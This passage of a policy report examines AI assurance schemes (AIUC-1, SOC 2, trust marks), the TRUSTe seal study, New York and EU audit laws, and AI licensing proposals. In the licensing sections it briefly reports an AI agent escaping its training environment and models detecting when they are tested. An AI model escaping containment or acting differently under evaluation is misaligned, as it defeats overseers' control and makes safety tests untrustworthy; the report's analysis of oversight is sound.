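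The test library contains more than 5,000 attack scenarios, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. By the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 independent trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700. Mindgard adds that the total reflects coverage across categories and includes many versions of the same attack, so the trials are not independent.

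Fin, a certified maker of customer service agents, explains in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and that AIUC requires new technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. If a chatbot changes every week, quarterly testing might cover only 4 of the year's 52 versions. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board recommends targeted reassessment after a material change, such as wider permissions or a different customer population. A buyer should find out whether the certified company has agreed to such reassessments.

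AIUC also argues there that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a configured agent is properly controlled. The scope of each certificate is therefore very important. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so each vendor decides what qualifies and what to submit. The medical chatbot's maker could get its appointment-booking agent certified and put the badge on a website that also offers medical advice. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to look closely at the safety and society controls, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

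KPMG, which has had one of its own agent systems certified, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. BSI markets the certificate as a way to demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Fin describes it better, despite having an interest in promoting it. Fin writes that the certificate does not guarantee an agent will always be safe, and tells buyers to ask for the full report and not just the badge.

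Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period after a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Someone who sees the badge in July therefore can't tell whether the agent passed in June, or failed and is awaiting repairs.

Critics of AIUC most often object to its many roles. It writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests their agents, issues the certificates, authorises the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would suffer from losses on the agents they insure.

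### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two organisations describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. American businesses have long asked for SOC 2 as standard when they buy software.

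The two parts cover different failures. A SOC 2 examiner might check whether former employees of the chatbot's maker can still get into the servers that hold patients' conversations. An AIUC-1 tester might check whether a stranger can trick the chatbot into revealing one of those conversations. Neither check is a clinical test. AIUC-1 does include tests for made-up answers, but a chatbot could pass them and still fail the committee's requirement on heart attacks.

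The criteria for both parts are changing, so a certificate or report means little unless the reader knows which version it refers to. AIUC revises its standard every quarter. The AICPA has proposed an update of the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering a promising step, though Desai heads a firm that sells such audits. Desai also gives buyers a useful test of independence, writing that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls under review. By Schellman's own description, AIUC helps companies fix their gaps before it tests them. This help may well make agents safer, but it also means that AIUC is partly judging its own advice. ISO's general rules forbid certifiers of management systems from acting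 as consultants to the companies they certify.

### Other marks

TrustArc, an American privacy company, also advises the companies it assesses. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* describes a gap analysis, suggested fixes and ready-made templates, followed by a seal, a letter of attestation and an annual review. The seven areas it assesses match the characteristics of trustworthy AI in a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and include safety, reliability and fairness. However, the page's main promise is that companies can show they have implemented AI "with data protection and privacy in mind", which is narrower than those seven areas and describes intentions as much as results.

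Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, sells an AI Trust Mark for individual AI systems. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark, Testing & Independent Assurance* distinguishes the mark from ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers the organisation. The tests can cover robustness, fairness, transparency, security and human oversight, depending on how the customer will use the system and how risky it is. Nemko's main example is a Samsung system that lets technicians diagnose faults in home appliances remotely. The page's list of common questions includes who performs the independent assurance and how often a company must renew the mark, but both have carried only the placeholder "[answer]".

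The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a programme called CertifAIEd, in which IEEE-authorised assessors examine products against criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The IEEE also certifies people under the same name, so a buyer who sees "CertifAIEd" has to find out whether it refers to a product or to someone who works for the company.

Singapore's government introduced AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework with free software that a company can run on its own systems. It covers 11 principles through technical tests and questions about procedures, and produces a report without a pass mark or certificate. Its developers state that it doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. It is a first-party check unless an outsider runs the tests. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the software, tried third-party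 testing by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation concluded that testers shouldn't expect suitable test data to exist already, and that they should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.

| Scheme | What it covers | Criteria | Who examines | How long it lasts | Who vets the examiner | What the public may read |
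| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | International standard; the company sets its own targets | A certifier such as BSI | Three years, with yearly audits | National accreditors, if the certifier applies | The certificate and its scope, but usually not the audit report |
| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and the controls around it | AIUC's standard, revised quarterly | AIUC tests; an audit firm reviews evidence | 12 months, with tests at least every three months | AIUC authorises the audit firms | The badge; buyers can ask for the report |
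| SOC 2 | Controls over systems and customer data | AICPA criteria, now under revision | An accounting firm | No expiry date; the report covers a past date or period | Accountancy regulators and fellow accountants | Usually nothing; customers get the report in confidence |
| TrustArc | AI data practices in a product, service or operation | TrustArc's own, in seven areas | TrustArc | Annual review | Not stated | The seal, and a letter if the holder shares it |
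| Nemko AI Trust Mark | One AI system | Nemko's tests, based partly on NIST and ISO frameworks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The mark |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product or a person | IEEE criteria on four ethical topics | Assessors authorised by the IEEE | A fixed term | The IEEE | The mark |
| AI Verify | One AI system | 11 principles | The company, or a tester it hires | No certificate to expire | Nobody has to | Whatever the company publishes |

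Public registers help a little. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, lets companies display the AIUC-1 mark and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in its public register of cloud and AI services. A buyer can use the register to confirm that a company holds the certificate it advertises, but finding out what the examiner saw is much harder.

### How much a mark should change a buyer's mind

Even a buyer who knows what a certifier examines needs to know how often it passes bad systems. Suppose a certifier examines 1,000 AI systems, of which 800 are safe, and gives its mark to 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones.

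| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unsafe | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A marked system has an 86% chance (760/880) of being safe. A buyer choosing at random from all systems would get a safe one 80% of the time, so the mark raises that chance by only six percentage points, even though the certifier recognises nearly every safe system.

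The size of the improvement depends on how much more often safe systems get the mark than unsafe ones. Before seeing the mark, the odds that a system is safe are 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. The mark multiplies those odds by the ratio of the pass rates, 0.95/0.60 or about 1.6, giving 6.3 to 1. Failing more unsafe systems would help a buyer far more than passing more safe ones. If the certifier passed every safe system, the probability that a marked system is safe would rise only from 86% to 87%. If it instead passed just 10% of unsafe systems, the probability would rise to 97%.

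In this example, a missing mark is much more informative than a mark. Only 40 of the 120 unmarked systems (33%) are safe. But that depends on the certifier having examined every system. In a voluntary scheme, buyers usually can't tell a company that failed from one that never applied.

Voluntary application can also reverse the effect of the mark. Suppose that all the makers of unsafe systems apply, because they badly need the reassurance it offers, but only half the makers of safe systems do. The certifier, as strict as before, now marks 380 safe systems and 120 unsafe ones. A marked system is therefore 76% likely to be safe, which is worse than choosing at random, while 84% of unmarked systems are safe. Economists call this adverse selection, where the companies keenest to get the mark are the ones that buyers should least want to deal with.

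With these pass rates, the mark becomes misleading once fewer than about 63% of safe makers apply. But if every safe maker applied and only half of the unsafe ones did, perhaps for fear of being found out, a marked system would have a 93% chance of being safe. Data are needed to determine which effect occurs for a given mark.

### What happened with the TRUSTe seal

The best data come from privacy seals on websites. TRUSTe started as a non-profit in the 1990s and awarded a seal that sites such as Microsoft and eBay displayed. It later became a for-profit company and renamed itself TrustArc in 2017. Its AI certification still comes with a TRUSTe seal.

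Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. Researchers, like buyers, usually can't observe a site's trustworthiness directly, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.) The sample was about 529,000 of the most popular websites, including 924 with the seal.

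| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

So sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. The effect was weaker but still statistically significant when he compared only sites with sign-up forms and downloads, which may have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and also be more likely to want a seal.

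The share of seal holders that were untrustworthy seems to have risen over time. None of the 28 holders in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman had to apply recent ratings to the older lists, so these figures assume that each site's trustworthiness had not changed.

TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves and on users' complaints. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it investigated a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

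TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website to qualify. Neither claim rebuts Edelman's point, and a 12% failure rate is compatible with any mixture of good and bad sites among those that passed. TRUSTe also pointed out that two of the four companies Edelman had singled out no longer held certificates, which Edelman (2006) accepted.

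A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor did not measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could bombard its users with email and still meet TRUSTe's privacy rules, provided it disclosed what it did with their addresses. Edelman replies that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That's plausible, but it means the result is partly about users misunderstanding the seal. TRUSTe may also have made every certified site somewhat better while attracting worse-than-average applicants. Edelman compared different sites at one time, so the study can't rule this out. Even so, a buyer choosing between two sites would have been wrong to prefer the one with the seal.

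TRUSTe's defence became harder to accept in November 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with the company. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. The FTC alleged that the company had skipped the recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Visitors to the affected websites could not tell, because the seal looked the same either way. The same could happen with an AI mark that depends on quarterly tests, unless the certifier publishes the date and result of each test.

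Edelman suggests that a seal like this can survive if enough users never stop believing it, or if some are slow to stop, because later holders benefit from the reputation of the early, trustworthy ones. Companies behaved as if the seal influenced visitors. Hundreds renewed it every year, though they could easily have tested whether removing it affected sales. Edelman also cites a study of price-comparison sites, in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. TRUSTe's own terms, however, prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

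Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor run by the Better Business Bureau, were more trustworthy. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record on complaints, and it examined them in more detail. Only 3 of the 287 holders of its privacy seal in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance, and it did not persist when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. But there was no sign of the clear adverse selection found at TRUSTe.

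BBBOnLine's care made it slow, and it built up a backlog of applicants. When Edelman was writing, it had issued only 631 certificates, according to its website. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Its less demanding reliability seal had about 50,000 members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

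## What happens when audits or licences are made compulsory?

Voluntary marks can attract the wrong applicants, as the TRUSTe seal apparently did. Requiring every company to undergo an audit should prevent this. Two laws that make audits compulsory have now produced enough of them for researchers to judge how well the laws work. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year. Both laws have achieved less than their wording suggests, for reasons that are also relevant to proposals to require a licence before a company releases a powerful AI model.

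### New York's audits of hiring software

An employer in New York City that uses software to screen applicants for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software. To compare results across sexes and races, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software passes to the next stage. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

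Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software screens 400 men and 300 women.

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.30/0.30 = 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 72 | 24% | 0.24/0.30 = 0.80 |

If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, so the software in this example is exactly at the threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software had a ratio of 0.3 would comply with it by posting the figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The calculation also ignores age and disability, and it doesn't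 show whether the software picks good employees, since software that chose people at random would usually have ratios close to 1.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the law relies on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to read the audits and make better-informed choices, which gives employers and software companies a reason to reduce bias. This can work only if job seekers can find the audits.

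For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Those employers might not have used hiring software, might have decided that the law didn't cover their software, or might have had an audit and kept the result private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has posted no audit is breaking the law.

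Employers have this much discretion because of how the city defined the software. They need an audit only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

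An employer that gets an audit may have good reason to hide it. A rejected applicant could use a bad ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the fine for posting nothing. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If employers mostly publish flattering audits, the public record will make hiring software look fairer than it is. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8.

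In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit usually reports many ratios, so this figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386. The law has therefore brought some possible discrimination to light, but many of the audits are hard to rely on. Some used made-up test data, which can't show how the software treats real people. At least one of these used scores from a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

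Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are missing and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

passed/(applicants + *x*) and (passed + *x*)/(applicants + *x*)

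Suppose that another 50 people in the invented example did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 72/350, or 20.6%, and their impact ratio would be 0.69. If it selected them all, the rate would be 122/350, or 34.9%, and the ratio 1.16. So the published 0.80 could be consistent with clear discrimination against women or with none. By this method, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that all the missing people are unlikely to come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

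The city was not well placed to catch any of this, because it set up no central register of audits and depends on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

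If the department catches one violation in 17, the maximum fine for a full year has an expected cost of only about $32,000. An employer that posts nothing probably runs even less risk, because a review of posted audits can't catch it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Enforcement may therefore improve, but that won't change the definition or add a minimum ratio.

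### The yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

Companies have much less room to dispute whether the DSA's audit duty covers them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines as "very large" once they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million EU users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*) and has until the end of December to comply. Auditors will therefore soon have to examine an AI chatbot under rules that the EU wrote mainly for social media and online shops.

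The platform chooses its auditor and, as Google (2025) notes in a report on its own audits, pays for the work. The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill to audit algorithms. It can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the platform related consulting in the previous year. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) adds that the auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance, the more demanding of the two levels accountants use.

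For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then publishes a response.

From the overall results, the auditors look strict. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in 2024, the first round, 18 of the 19 audits included negative conclusions, with Wikipedia the only exception. In 2025 the auditors gave negative opinions to 19 of the 21 platforms whose results Compact counted. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat a fully positive one. But one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative, and the DSA contains dozens of obligations, some of them minor. The most frequent failures in 2025 concerned content moderation, according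 to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. (KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.)

The auditors were much more lenient on the broadest duties. Under Articles 34 and 35, a platform must assess whether its service creates systemic risks, such as spreading illegal content or harming children, and must then reduce them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that only X, formerly Twitter, received negative conclusions on these duties. The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and whether its paperwork was in order. As with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a platform could pass even if it poorly understood the harm it was causing.

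*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) shows how this happened when the accounting firm EY audited Facebook. The DSA contains many vague words, such as "timely" and "frequently", which somebody has to define before anyone can check compliance. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY copied the text of the law and used Meta's definition where Meta had defined a term. Meta considers that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year, and it then blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient. He could object to it only because the audit report disclosed it, which is a benefit of compulsory publication.

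Auditors also avoided assessing the platforms' algorithms. EY wrote in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. These algorithms determine what hundreds of millions of people see, so a platform's risks are hard to assess without examining them. If ChatGPT's auditor used the same wording, the audit would exclude most of the product.

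Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems across the first 19 reports in how auditors verified transparency practices. Transparency duties ought to be easier to audit than systemic risks, since the auditor can compare a platform's published numbers with its records.

### The auditor that X replaced

Several auditors also refused to reach conclusions on any duty that the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit for this reason. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised this approach, because the Commission might hold evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37, which sets out the audit duty, expressly allows such gaps, and that EY itself reported full cooperation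 from Facebook. The practice is odd for a safeguard, because the public gets no independent opinion on the duties that a regulator suspects a platform of neglecting.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice and reached negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks, even though the Commission was investigating both. For example, X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation.

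X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the DSA does not require companies to keep the same one. But other auditors can see that the one firm that failed X on these duties lost the client. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, based on its own investigation.

The third round is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents available on December 1, 2026. In their own risk assessments, the companies now treat generative AI as a source of many kinds of harm, while a year earlier most called it an emerging threat. Google has added risks from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X, which the Commission is investigating over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, mostly discusses AI images that people make elsewhere.

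The most encouraging sign in this round is that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines on protecting minors that the Commission published in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant for the second year running. Explicit guidelines may make it easier for an auditor to reject a client's arguments. However, FTI was also strict with X without any such guidelines, so the choice of auditor may matter more.

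### Why a duty to audit can achieve so little

New York and the EU made different choices, and their laws have different weaknesses.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether a company is covered | In practice, the employer | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| What the auditor compares with what | Selection rates of different groups | The platform's conduct with the law, often as the platform interprets it |
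| What counts as a bad result | Nothing | A negative conclusion |
| What the company must do about one | Post it | Publish a response, which can be a refusal |
| Who might act on it | Job seekers, or a city department that relies on complaints | The Commission, after its own investigation |

An audit requirement reduces harm only if the law covers the harmful system, the auditor's criteria reveal the harm, and somebody with power over the company acts on the finding. If each of these happened half the time, independently of the others, the law would correct about 12 of every 100 harmful systems, and perfect coverage would raise that number only to 25. This may be roughly why the DSA, with its much better coverage, has still disappointed researchers. Fixing only the most obvious of the three weaknesses is unlikely to help much, and the same will be true of Illinois's audit duty for AI developers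 and the assessments under the EU's AI Act.

Compulsory audits have been of some use under both laws. Researchers know about bad impact ratios in New York and how Meta interprets "frequently" only because the laws forced companies to publish. But readers learn more from these audits about which documents companies keep than about who is harmed.

### Should the release of a powerful model require a licence?

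A company that must have an audit can keep selling its product even if nobody reads the report. A licence addresses this problem because the company can't release the product until an official has read the evidence and approved the release.

Proposals for compulsory AI licences became prominent in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, included licences among the ways a government could enforce safety standards for the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

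The argument assumes that the harms would be severe and hard to reverse, that tests can detect them before release, and that an authority would be able to refuse approval.

The case for requiring audits or licences when the possible harm is severe starts from the limits of lawsuits. If a medical chatbot recommends a wrong dose, the patient can sue, and the threat of damages gives the maker a reason to be careful. That threat doesn't work when the harm is larger than the company could pay for, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Some releases also can't be undone, because anyone can keep a copy of a model's weights once the developer has published them.

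Few AI products could cause harm on that scale, though, so requiring a licence for all of them would mostly burden companies that pose no such risk. In their 2023 essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues examined four popular proposals, including licensing, and warned that regulation often fails to match the harm it is supposed to prevent. A licence required only at release may also come too late. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment. A licence for training would have covered that model where a release licence would not, but officials would have to decide whether to grant it before anyone could test the model.

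The premise that tests can show whether a model is safe looks weaker now than it did in 2023. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but even a long series of clean results can miss rare failures, and recent models often detect that they are being tested. How much this weakens the case for a licence depends on how severe the harm would be.

Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous and that releasing a dangerous one does 99 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. An authority that weighs harm against benefit should then refuse any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. (At exactly 1%, the expected harm, 0.01 × 99, equals the expected benefit, 0.99 × 1.) Suppose also that the authority's test wrongly fails 10% of safe models.

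| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing | What the authority should do with a model that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.7% | Allow it |
| 40% | 1.3% | Refuse it |

With the weaker test, the authority should refuse every model, including those that pass, so the licence becomes a ban. People who want to halt frontier development might welcome that, but most supporters of licensing want something else. Even with the better test, seven of every eight models that fail would be safe, and their makers would have reason to complain. A real authority would also face pressure to approve models despite a weak test, and the public would read the licence as proof of safety.

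### Can an authority refuse?

A government can give an authority the legal power to refuse a licence, but critics doubt that the authority would use that power well. One worry is that large developers would shape the rules to suit themselves. Many people were suspicious when Altman asked for licences in 2023, since OpenAI was already ahead and licensing would slow down competitors trying to catch up. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that year in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing would concentrate power in the companies with access to the best models. Lobbying narrowed a definition in New York's law, even though the law required only a published audit and carried a modest fine. Companies would fight much harder over a rule that could keep a product worth billions off the market.

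Incumbents could also benefit without any lobbying, because the cost of applying doesn't depend much on a company's size. Even an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level could ruin a small company, though a frontier developer would barely notice the cost. The usual answer is to exempt models below some threshold of capability or computing power, which would protect the maker of an ordinary medical chatbot. But as training becomes more efficient, small companies can build what only the largest could build a few years earlier. The government must then either lower the threshold and burden more small firms, or leave it alone and miss dangerous models.

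Developers abroad and those who publish their models' weights are harder to regulate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, partly because the cost of training a capable model was falling quickly. OpenAI's *AI policy window* now makes a similar prediction, that models from around the world, including open ones, will keep getting closer to today's frontier and become widely available.

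The DSA provides some evidence that governments can regulate foreign companies that want customers in their countries. Nearly half the companies the Commission has designated as very large are non-American, including Chinese ones such as TikTok and Temu, and it has fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million. A licensing authority could likewise bar a foreign developer from selling a model in the country. That works less well if the developer publishes the weights for free and has no sales to lose. The authority could still forbid domestic companies from hosting the model, which would keep it out of most businesses, but somebody planning a crime could download it anyway.

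Because of this gap, a national licence seems much better at controlling what hospitals and banks use than at stopping a determined criminal. But the argument for licences rests mostly on preventing catastrophes, and one criminal with a copy of the weights could be enough to cause one. A licence could still delay such a catastrophe if the most dangerous models come first from a few large developers, as they have so far. Whether a delay of some months justifies the burden of licensing depends on whether anyone uses that time to prepare.

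Only an international agreement could close the gap completely, and even some supporters of one have doubted that it could stop everybody. In their 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They favoured an international authority that could inspect the largest projects, and wanted to exempt smaller ones from licences and audits.

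### Altman and Brockman's proposal for capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. This resembles a licence in that the developer has to show that going ahead is safe, rather than others having to prove that it is dangerous.

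Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers may not go below without permission.

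Perplexity is a single number that developers can calculate cheaply, and it might be harder to dispute than a list of dangerous abilities. But it shares some faults with New York's impact ratio, because it measures something related to the harm and can miss the harm itself. Connecting a model to hospital prescribing systems or a power grid would not change its perplexity. The score also depends on the text, so developers would have to agree on a common set of passages and keep them out of training.

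Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the real concern. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold that moves only when safeguards improve would still restrain developers until then. But it is fair to object that a developer that judges its own safeguards can move the threshold whenever it likes.

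The argument for shared limits is that careful developers lose ground if they act alone. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On the day they published their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The two companies want similar things and each has slowed down voluntarily at least once, but neither can make the other do so again.

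According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. Such a body could be the authority that the November proposal lacks. It would need the right to inspect the companies, staff who understand the evidence, and governments willing to enforce a refusal against their own leading developers.

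## Can licensed private bodies make up for regulators short of staff and expertise?

An authority that can refuse a model or revoke an auditor's licence needs staff who understand the evidence, and few governments employ many such people. One popular answer is for governments to license private bodies to do most of the work. This helps only if judging the private bodies takes much less skill and effort than judging the AI systems themselves.

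### How little the regulators have

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests AI models for the federal government. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Assuming an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

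A bill before Congress would authorise $20 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, has told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources.

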